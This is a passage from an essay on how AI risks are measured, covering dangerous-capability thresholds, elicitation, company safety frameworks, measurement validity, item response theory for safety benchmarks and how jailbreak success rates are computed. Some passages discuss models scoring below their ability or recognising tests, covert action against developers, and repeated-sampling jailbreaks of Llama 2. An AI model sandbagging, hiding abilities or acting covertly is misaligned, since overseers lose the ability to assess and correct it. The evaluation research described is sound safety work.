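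The rule also explains why these evaluators are willing to test a model apart from its setting. The draft European AI Act classed certain applications as high-risk, but Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model with dangerous enough capabilities could pose a risk even in a seemingly harmless application. They wanted both the setting and the model tested, but wrote only about testing the model. They also left out two kinds of harm that together cover most of what sociotechnical researchers study. The first is harm that depends mostly on social and economic forces, because testing a model reveals little about it. The second is harm from models that do important tasks badly, because existing tests were already suited to it.

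### The cost of missing a dangerous ability

A simple calculation shows why evaluators might accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a model has a certain dangerous ability. Let *M* be the harm from a miss (treating a dangerous model as safe), and *F* the harm from a false alarm (treating a safe model as dangerous). Safeguards are justified when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the company should add safeguards when the model is more likely than not to have the ability. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, it should add them whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

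For harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, developers also have to prepare before they have clear evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call this an evidence dilemma in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's methods.

The calculation depends on how much more harm a missed danger does than a false alarm, which nobody has measured. False alarms do some harm, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks some students and vaccine researchers. A test that flags every model would never miss a dangerous one, but it would be useless for deciding which models need safeguards. Evaluators therefore need a test on which a low score means the model probably lacks the dangerous ability.

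### From a threat model to a decision

Suppose that a company wants to know whether its new model would help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. Its evaluators could reason as follows:

1. **Threat model.** They settle on a small gang with little expertise that wants to break into the hospital's network and lock its files.
2. **Capability threshold.** They work out the least the model would have to do to make this plan feasible, such as finding an unknown flaw in common network software and exploiting it with little human help.
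3. **Proxy tasks.** They cannot attack a real hospital, so they build practice networks with similar flaws.
4. **Elicitation.** They try to get the model's best performance, using better prompts, software tools, more computing time and sometimes further training.
5. **Score.** They count how many networks the model breaks into and compare the result with a score that they chose in advance to represent the threshold.
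6. **Safety margin.** They set an alarm below that score, in case the model improves before the next test or outsiders get more out of it than they did.
7. **Decision.** If the model stays below the alarm, the company releases it without special protection against this threat. Otherwise it investigates further or adds safeguards.

Google DeepMind takes roughly this approach. According to Shah and colleagues, its researchers define thresholds at which misuse could occur and map each one to a score on a set of tasks. They typically use the results to argue that a model lacks the abilities that serious misuse would require and so needs no safeguards against it. They also forecast when a future model will reach a threshold, so that safeguards are ready in time.

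Choosing the score that matches the threshold is one of the hardest steps to defend. If the gang needs to break into one hospital, the matching score might be 20% of the practice networks or 70%, depending on how those networks compare with real ones, which often have staff watching for intruders. Kane's advice to write out every assumption is useful here, because a precise score can make a rough guess about the threshold look like a measurement.

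Safety margins raise a similar problem. An early version of Anthropic's safety policy mentioned a margin to cover a sixfold scale-up of its models. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin. The company could not predict margins with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged that this posed little risk at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

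### Why a low score is only a lower bound

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. Let *S*(*e*) be the model's score under elicitation method *e*. The model's full ability is the highest value of *S*(*e*) over all the methods an attacker could use. Testers try only some of these methods, so their best score is a lower bound on the full ability, provided the test is sound. If the answers were in the training data, the score can be too high.

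Even simple methods can reveal more of a model's ability. In chain-of-thought prompting, the tester has the model reason in writing before it answers. In best-of-*N* sampling, the tester collects *N* answers and keeps the best. If a model solves a task on 5% of independent tries, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries, and an attacker who can recognise the right answer can take advantage of this. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked such basic techniques, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

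The better the elicitation, the more reassuring a low score should be. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that a model without it always scores low. With weak elicitation, a model with the ability might still score low 60% of the time, so a low score reduces the probability only from 20% to 13%. With strong elicitation, a model with the ability might score low only 5% of the time, and a low score would reduce the probability to 1.2%.

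Even a 1.2% probability is too high if a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A second test of the same quality would reduce the probability to about 0.06%, but only if the two tests fail independently. Often they don't, because a team that overlooks a method in one test is likely to overlook it in the next.

Before a low score counts as good evidence that a model is unable to do something, the evaluators have to defend several further claims:

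- **The tasks are necessary and not too hard.** If attackers could skip a step or do it an easier way, failing at that step means little.
- **The elicitation matches what attackers could do later.** A company can withdraw a model from its website when someone discovers a better method. It cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.
- **The model did its best.** A model may score below its ability because its training taught it to refuse, or because it recognises the test.
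- **Attackers cannot get the missing ability elsewhere.** Shevlane and colleagues note that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply it.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker may work much harder than a company's own experts, so the experts' failure to do harm with a model doesn't show that outsiders would fail too. When Shah and colleagues test safeguards, they compensate by giving the attacking team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them. Nobody knows exactly how much extra effort a given advantage makes up for.

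Developers can combine all of these claims in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues distinguish inability cases, in which the developer argues that the model cannot cause the harm, from red-teamed cases, in which the developer accepts that it could and uses the results of attempted attacks to argue that the safeguards are strong enough. An inability case is simpler because it does not depend on safeguards, but low scores are not enough to support it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers found that one such case also relied on assumptions about what a harmful model would need, and that its evidence did not establish those assumptions.

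### What three companies require of their tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a policy on severe risks and revised it at least once. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. All three policies rely on thresholds, but they require different things of a test.

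| Policy | What the evidence should establish | How hard testers should try |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether models have passed thresholds, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, and how much risk remains after safeguards | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, with no specific rule on elicitation |
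| OpenAI, version 2 | Whether a model may have reached a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Enough to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get, using the best settings and tools and a version that rarely refuses |
| Google, version 3.1 | How close a model is to the level at which it could contribute to severe harm through weapons, cyberattack, manipulation or AI research | "Appropriate" tools and computing time, based on the systems that people will probably build with the model |

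OpenAI comes closest to the reasoning about lower bounds. It assumes that a model may do more in real use than any single round of elicitation shows, because tools and methods keep improving. It also sets scores in advance for its automated tests and follows up worrying results with slower work, such as attacks by human experts.

Google also warns that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities, and concludes that its assessments must be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect other groups to try much harder than it does. There it also uses evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work, which is the kind of real-world evidence that sociotechnical researchers ask for.

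A low result matters most under Google's policy. If the assessment finds a model below every threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable and requires nothing further. Its thresholds are the minimum abilities needed for the main *foreseeable* paths to severe harm, so the rule also depends on whether anyone has foreseen the path an attacker takes.

Anthropic now puts less weight on particular tests. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It recommends this standard to the whole industry. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the standard for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. Every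 three to six months it publishes a Risk Report with its threat models, test results, safeguards and estimate of the remaining risk. Readers can judge whether the elicitation was good enough, but only after the company has done the work, and they have less to check a test against than they do under OpenAI's rule.

None of the three policies specifies how much more effort an attacker might make than the company's testers, or how likely it must be that testers missed an ability before the company has to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), an independent assessment, scored twelve such policies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would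 have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

The scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. They also measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The criteria are demanding and come from a framework that one of the assessors, Siméon Campos, had earlier proposed with other researchers. Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may score low against industries with decades of practice. Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies, so the totals no longer describe the current versions, but all three current policies lack a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

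### When models pass the tests

Many dangerous-capability tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but can't confirm one. Evaluators choose tasks that anyone capable of a given attack should be able to do. A model that fails them despite good elicitation probably can't help much with the attack. But a model that passes may still lack something else the attack requires, such as practical laboratory skill.

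This design was convenient while models were weak. Some models now outscore experts with doctorates on biology and chemistry tests, so such tests can no longer rule out the danger, though a high score doesn't prove it either. Suppose again that evaluators are 20% sure that a model has a dangerous ability. If 95% of models with the ability would pass the test, but so would 90% of models without it, a pass raises the probability only to 21%, which makes the test almost useless even though its scoring is as accurate as before.

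The companies have started to describe this problem themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

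"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, so OpenAI's announcement doesn't prove that Astra had the ability. But a company that takes seriously the harm a missed ability could cause has to act on the possibility. With this much caution, the threshold may stop distinguishing between models. Once a company can't rule out an ability in any of its new models, they all need the same safeguards, and it has to decide on release some other way.

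It could build harder tests, though a better model may soon pass those too. It could run trials that measure uplift, the gain in people's success at a task when they use the model. These trials give more direct evidence but are slow and expensive. Or it could argue that the model's safeguards work, instead of arguing that the model is incapable. Shah and colleagues say that current methods can measure how hard it is to get past safeguards, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

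Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a long argument of this mixed kind about models that might act against their developers' wishes. Its first claim is about ability: the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Other claims concern propensity, for example that severe misalignment that shows up everywhere and has gone unnoticed is very unlikely. Others concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models did misbehave. The report also claims that its threat models are sufficient, and it lists among its limitations that the AI models may be better at covert action, or at recognising tests, than Anthropic believes. Such an argument can still hold if a model scores high on any single test, but it can go wrong in many more ways than a finding that the model can't do the task.

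### The charge against academic testing

In the frontier-risk view, much academic research mistakenly draws conclusions about what AI can do from basic tests of a weak model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 112,303 records that matched keywords about language models. Of these, 18,574 met their criteria for studies that evaluate such models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

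They compared the models in each paper with the best one publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. They measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Among the 12,668 papers they could analyse this way, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between the tested models and the best available ones was growing by about 4 points a year.

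The papers often left out how the researchers had used the model. Of the full texts on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor show how small shortfalls in a test could compound. If a test falls short in nine independent ways, and each preserves 90% of the model's performance, about 39% of it remains (0.9⁹). They warn that real settings are not independent and that one can partly make up for another, so this figure is only an illustration.

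They also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small model without tools. This is false reassurance for anyone worried about dangerous abilities, because a failure by last year's cheap model is very weak evidence about this year's best one.

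The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. Researchers who stated dates may have been more careful than the rest, but the difference is large enough to treat the headline figure with caution. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so their audit cannot show how many of the studies' conclusions were wrong.

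Testing an older model can also be the right choice. If a hospital uses a cheap older model with its reasoning feature turned off, researchers who want to know how it treats patients should test that model with that setting. The best available model with expert prompts is a system the hospital's patients never encounter. Researchers go wrong when they draw conclusions beyond the model and settings they tested, and a frontier-risk evaluator would make the same mistake by presenting a model's best performance as its ordinary behaviour.

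### What an upper limit leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability would not show how much harm to expect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, neither of which a capability test measures directly.

Suppose *n* groups a year attempt a certain attack, a successful attack kills *H* people, and access to a model raises each group's chance of success from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The expected number of extra deaths a year is *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*. If ten groups try each year, the model raises their chances from 1% to 2%, and a success kills 10,000 people, the model causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. If only one group tries every ten years, the figure is 10. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both cases.

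If frontier-risk evaluators can show that a model gives attackers no help, then *p*₁ equals *p*₀, and the model adds no expected harm from this kind of attack, however many people try it. The main attraction of looking for an upper limit is that evaluators do not need to know who the attackers are or how many people they would kill, both of which are very hard to estimate. But this works only for attacks that the evaluators have thought of, and only while they can rule out substantial help.

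The policies already consider some factors besides ability. When a model passes a threshold for misuse, Google considers who will have access to it, how well the safeguards work and how often similar harm has occurred. It also considers whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected, since its own release would then add little risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry if every company measures itself against its competitors. Anthropic may also make such comparisons, but when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish the comparison and explain how it affected the decision.

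An upper limit also doesn't show who would be harmed. Two attacks with the same expected number of deaths could harm very different groups of people, and the burden of preventing them could also fall on different groups. If a company blocks detailed answers about pathogens for everyone except approved institutions, a biologist at a well-known university may get an exemption within days, while one at a small clinic in a poor country may never get one. A test of what the model can do would not detect this difference.

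## The view that one measurement standard can serve both

Some researchers think one measurement standard can serve both communities. Each community turns an abstract concept into a number and draws a conclusion from it, so each can answer the same questions about its tests, even if the answers differ. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) puts these questions into a single sentence for evaluators to complete, extending Adcock and Collier's four-level framework.

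### One sentence with four blanks

The sentence is "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". An instance is one thing that testers score, such as a single reply. The amount is what they report about all the instances together, such as an average. For example, they could measure a maths tutor's average (amount) performance (concept) on questions (instances) from South Korea's university entrance exam (population).

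Under the four-level framework, testers define the concept, choose a procedure for measuring it, and then apply the procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues want them to do the same for the other three blanks. Suppose the population is every search that Americans make with a certain product in a year. The testers might choose to sample 10,000 searches at random from the company's logs, and then draw the sample. If the logs exclude searches by people who opted out of data collection, the procedure doesn't match the definition, and the result may be wrong for the whole population.

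Even the choice of instance, such as a reply alone or a reply with its question, can change a result. "Yes, that's true" is harmful if the user asked whether people from a certain country are lazy, but a tester who scores replies without the questions will miss this. Testers can also revise earlier choices. If their results vary too much from sample to sample, for instance, they can change how they select replies or rewrite the scorers' instructions.

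### The same template for stereotyping and for pathogens

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the template with ChatSearch, an imaginary search assistant. People who tried to make it misbehave got it to stereotype people, and the company now wants to know how often it does so in typical use. A frontier-risk evaluator could use the same template to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. *ABC-Bench* is a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), such tests should cover abilities that could help an attacker do serious biological harm, and their threat models should draw on past bioterrorist attempts and new technology. The table shows one way to fill in the template for each test.

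| Choice | Stereotyping in ChatSearch | Help with making a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Attributing a trait to people because of their group | Ability to plan and correct the laboratory work in a threat model |
| How to measure the concept | Trained annotators look for a list of patterns | Biologists mark harmless tasks that need the same skills |
| Instance | One reply, with the query before it | One complete attempt at a task, using software tools |
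| Population | Typical queries from American users | All the attempts that the attackers in the threat model could make |
| How to sample the population | Random selection from the logs | Experts try the most effective methods they can find |
| Amount | Share of replies that stereotype | Success rate with the most effective method |
| How to estimate the amount | Share in the sample, with a margin of error | Highest success rate among the methods tried |

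The two traditions differ most over the population and the amount. The ChatSearch team wants to know what typical users see, so its sample must resemble typical use. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that sampling from people trying to make the system misbehave would probably make the team vastly overestimate the rate of stereotyping. A sample of typical queries would not suit the pathogen test, because it would reveal little about a determined attacker.

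Standard statistics also help much more with the ChatSearch test than with the pathogen test. Suppose questions about nationality make up half of the team's sample but only 2% of real queries, and ChatSearch stereotypes in 10% of its replies to them and 0.1% of its other replies. The rate in the sample is then about 5%. The team can correct this to about 0.3% by weighting each type of query by its share of real use. The pathogen testers can't make a similar correction, because weighting the methods they tried gives no information about one they didn't try. *Comparison requires valid measurement* applies the same framework to attempts to get past a model's safeguards, with a threat model defining the population.

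### Starting from the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, start at the other end. Many people who make claims about AI rely on tests that somebody else designed for another purpose, so it is useful to ask what those tests can support. The answer depends on whether the claim is about something directly measurable and whether the test measured that same thing. The approach works in the same way for both kinds of harm:

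| What the claim is about | Stereotyping | Pathogens | What the evaluator has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing the test measured | ChatSearch stereotypes in 0.3% of replies to typical queries | The model correctly answers 70% of virology questions like those in the test | The test covers the relevant cases, and the result holds outside it (content and external validity) |
| Something else that is measurable | Recruiters who use ChatSearch will reject more older applicants | Novices who use the model will succeed more often in a laboratory | The scores predict this outcome (criterion validity) |
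| A construct | ChatSearch is prejudiced | The model understands virology | The scores agree with other tests of the construct and differ from tests of other things (construct validity) |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that written or simulated tests may not predict laboratory success, and claims about laboratory success matter most for biosecurity. The review also describes a test of proteins designed by language models, in which a model's tendency to refuse was a poor guide to how risky its designs were.

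Salaudeen and colleagues accept that a score can be useful if it predicts an outcome, even without agreement on the concept behind it. This suits frontier-risk evaluators, who mostly agree about which outcomes they fear. It helps less with stereotyping, because evaluators must first choose an outcome to predict, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm.

### Similar faults in both kinds of test

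If both communities face the same measurement problems, their tests should have similar faults. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. At least 27% of the benchmarks included questions chosen partly because they were easy to obtain. This can distort results. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that answers them correctly may fail with larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

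The review shows that these faults are common in academic benchmarks, but not that both communities share them. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, and the review left out companies' internal tests, where much frontier-risk evaluation takes place. Agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52) on the 46 papers that two experts reviewed.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, because the 210 safety benchmarks it covers include tests of both bias and resistance to attack. It reports that 170 of them (81%) test only for risks that the designers had defined in advance. A bias test might put the names of different groups into the same sentence, while an attack test might reuse prompts that have got past safeguards. A model can pass both and still fail in a way neither designer thought of. Another 33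 benchmarks search for new forms of known risks, and only two look for risks that nobody had foreseen.

The same review found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates, such as the share of biased replies or successful attacks. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. In 143 benchmarks (68%), the model answers a single message, although people often use chatbots for long conversations. Yu and colleagues consider the exact counts indicative, but most of these percentages are too high for small coding errors to change the conclusion.

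They recommend that benchmark designers estimate the probability and severity of harm, as safety engineers do. A failure rate alone depends on which prompts the designers chose. To better estimate the risk, Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots reply to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. For suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave substandard replies 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues then multiplied the number of teenagers who ask chatbots for such help by estimates of how often they ask, each product's share of users, and how common and severe the problem is. They estimated the potential harm from OpenAI's model to be about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because they assumed that 59% of the teenagers used OpenAI's product and 3% used Anthropic's.

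These figures rest on rough assumptions and describe possible rather than observed harm. The example still shows how two models with the same score can pose very different risks. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, also wants to connect frontier-risk evaluations to engineers' methods of risk analysis. That will be harder for pathogens than for teenagers' conversations, because researchers can't use a survey to count the likely attackers.

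### What eight safety tests measure

Advice to learn from social scientists is of limited use without their mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers need to apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results. One such model is item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A student who gets 15 hard questions right is probably more able than one who gets 15 easy ones right, although their raw scores are the same.

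Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, applied the theory to 192 language models and eight safety tests with 5,255 questions in total. They treated each language model as a student and the reply that a test rewards, usually a safe one, as the right answer. The probability that a language model gives the right answer is

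*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the language model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates abler from less able models. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If *a* is 2, a language model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time and one that is a unit below succeeds 12% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the question reveals much less about which is better.

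Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each language model's ability on each test, then looked for a few underlying factors that could explain which abilities rise and fall together. They did this for the 134 language models with complete results. A single "safety" factor explained only 47% of the variation and fitted the data badly, while three factors explained 77%:

- **Refusal strictness.** Models that refuse harmful requests on three of the tests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards them for answering harmless requests that look harmful.
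- **Truthfulness.** TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer go together, and this factor is almost unrelated to refusal strictness.
- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and a health test, Health-ORSC, go together, and this factor is moderately related to refusal strictness.

This makes an average of safety scores hard to interpret. A program that refused every request would get 100% on the three refusal tests and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 75%. Someone worried about pathogens may accept more unnecessary refusals than someone worried about patients who can't get health advice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that any combined score contains a choice about how to value these outcomes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also treats safety tests as measures of several different harms, not of one underlying ability.

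The names of the three factors are less well supported than the finding that one factor is not enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the names summarise a statistical pattern and are not necessarily validated constructs, and one of their checks supported two factors instead of three. The groups also match how the tests are scored. Language models score all four tests in the first group, other trained programs score the two in the second, and a search for fixed phrases scores the two in the third. Some of the pattern may therefore come from the scoring methods, which would be what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

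The study also shows how a tool for catching exam cheats can help test AI. The tool looks for improbable patterns of answers, such as a student failing easy questions but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some language models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of normal models, the method caught at least 80% of those that were extra cautious on some questions, but only 35% of those that were extra cautious throughout. Comparing each model with its own earlier results raised the total caught to at least 94%. A model trained to evade the method might be much harder to catch.

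None of the eight tests compares how a model treats different groups or measures how well it could carry out an attack. The study therefore supports using shared statistical tools, but it can't show that they work for the tests that matter most to each community.

### An objection to both averages and worst cases

Konstantinos Voudouris, a senior author of that study, had earlier criticised the way AI researchers use item response theory. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that neither benchmark averages nor searches for the worst case measure what a model is able or inclined to do. They compare using a benchmark to taking the temperature of tea by dipping eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate, a hand and some tubes of unknown liquid, and counting how many react. If five do, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter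 tea will tend to get a higher score, but the score also depends on which things happened to be available.

They think that item response theory often has the same weakness. A question counts as difficult because many models fail it, which doesn't explain what makes it difficult. A model's estimated ability can also change when researchers add other models to the study, even though the model itself has not changed.

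Voudouris and colleagues would measure an ability the way engineers measure the fragility of a glass, by finding the force that breaks it. Testers would decide in advance what makes a task harder, such as the number of steps in a cyberattack, then vary it and chart how the model's success rate changes. To measure an inclination, they would vary the incentives, for example by changing whether the model sees signs of monitoring. Predicting what a model will do may require both kinds of measurement. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that accounting for a model's inclinations as well as its abilities improved predictions of its performance.

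This approach could also help with tests that are too dangerous to run. Testers could measure a model on harmless tasks with similar demands and extrapolate to the dangerous ones, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody knows which features make most tasks hard for AI models, and that the main challenge is finding features shared by harmless and dangerous tasks. If a dangerous task needs a skill that none of the harmless ones test, the extrapolation could be badly wrong.

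This approach can fit the template of Chouldechova and colleagues. The amount could be, for instance, the level of difficulty at which a model's success rate falls below 50%. But the tea test would fit too, with the share of objects that react as the amount. Filling in all four blanks makes a test easier to criticise but doesn't provide a theory of what the test measures.

### What the template leaves undecided

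Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't help evaluators choose what to measure, interpret the results, or decide what to do about them. Suppose a company can afford only one of the two tests in the first table before it releases a model. A sociotechnical researcher might choose the stereotyping test, because the model will certainly have users it could demean. A frontier-risk researcher might choose the pathogen test, because a single success could kill thousands of people. The two researchers could agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about which test to run. If the company ran both, they could disagree about whether the results justify release.

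Much of the dispute between the two communities is about such priorities, and the template does not settle it. Some harms are also hard to fit into the template. A loss of public trust can build up over many years, with no obvious instance to sample, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the rate of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The best reply is that a measurement standard can be useful without settling disputes about values. In *Measurement Validity* (2001), Adcock and Collier clearly distinguished problems of measurement from disputes about concepts. Two political scientists who disagree about what democracy is can still check whether each other's index fits the definition its creator chose.

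Drawing this line removes some disagreements, such as complaints that the pathogen test ignores ordinary users or that the stereotyping test ignores attackers. Each complaint is about a population that the test was never meant to cover. Both would be fair if the company used either test alone to claim that its model is "safe". The line also lets more people take part in the remaining disagreements because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, people without technical training can challenge an explicit definition.

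Salaudeen and colleagues also partly connect measurements to decisions. They advise everyone involved to state how much risk they will accept before seeing the evidence, and to demand stronger evidence for claims that could lead to greater harm. Developers, outside auditors and other affected parties should then review the evidence together and publish their decision and their reasons. This would give frontier-risk researchers a higher standard of proof for catastrophic harms, and sociotechnical researchers a say for people outside the company. The advice does not specify how much risk to accept, or what to do if the company will accept more risk than the people who would be harmed will.

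## Averages, group differences and worst cases

Two evaluators can agree on what counts as a harmful reply, use the same prompts and scoring, and still disagree about which of two models is safer. One may measure the average failure rate, while the other measures the failure rate for a minority of users or under repeated attack. These are different estimands, and the choice between them can reverse the models' ranking. This is the choice of "amount" in the template of Chouldechova and colleagues.

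### Four answers to "how safe is it?"

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model fails on prompt *x* in a single try, for instance by giving a harmful reply, and let E stand for an average over the population of prompts. An evaluator could summarise the failures in at least four ways:

- Mean failure rate: E[*p*(*x*)]. This is the chance that a randomly chosen use goes wrong.
- Worst-group rate: the maximum over groups *g* of E[*p*(*x*) | *g*]. This is the mean failure rate for the group that has the highest one.
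- Highest single-prompt rate: the maximum over *x* of *p*(*x*). This is the failure rate on the model's weakest prompt.
- Any-of-*K* rate: E[1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))ᴷ]. This is the share of prompts that fail at least once if someone tries each of them *K* times, assuming that the tries are independent.

In an invented example, model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails 30% of the time on a tenth of the prompts, all of them about one group of people, and never fails on the rest.

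| Estimand | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1% | 3% | A |
| Worst-group rate | 1% | 30% | A |
| Highest single-prompt rate | 1% | 30% | A |
| Any-of-100 rate | 63% | 10% | B |

In 100 tries, nearly all of B's weak prompts fail at least once, but they are only a tenth of its prompts. Each of A's prompts has a small chance of failing on any try, so most of them eventually fail at least once. The ranking changes between ten and eleven tries. After ten, 9.6% of A's prompts and 9.7% of B's have failed at least once, and after eleven, the figures are 10.5% and 9.8%. An evaluator who reported only the figures for 100 tries would recommend B, which fails one group on almost a third of tries.

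For a given mean failure rate, spreading failures evenly over the prompts gives the highest any-of-*K* rate, because a second failure on the same prompt adds nothing to the count. It also gives the lowest worst-group rate. A developer could therefore improve one figure and worsen the other without changing how often the model fails.

"100 tries" is also ambiguous. The any-of-100 rate applies to an attacker who has one fixed goal and keeps repeating the same request. An attacker who would accept any harmful reply could go straight to one of B's weak prompts and succeed after about three tries on average, compared with 100 for A. If 100 users each send a different, randomly chosen prompt once, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for A (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% for B (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), so A is again safer.

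### Attack success rates that do not match

Researchers who try to make models misbehave usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they judge their attempts successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* shows that published studies sometimes compare an any-of-*K* rate with a single-try rate. In one such comparison, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) reported success rates on Meta's Llama 2 of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

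However, they had collected 392 replies for each goal with their own method and had a program pick the most promising one, while they had collected only one reply per goal with the older method. A goal with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The new method may still be better, but these two numbers can't show it.

The critics ran their own experiment with 100 harmful requests, collecting 49 replies to each under a range of settings. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose as the settings made the replies more varied. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. The failures had become more evenly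 spread across requests, as in model A.

Repetition can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 methods, allowing about 50 tries each, with a baseline of sending the plain request once. When the critics repeated the plain requests 50 times on one version of Llama 2, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%. The two studies judged success differently, so these figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a new method should have to beat simple repetition before anyone considers it much of an advance.

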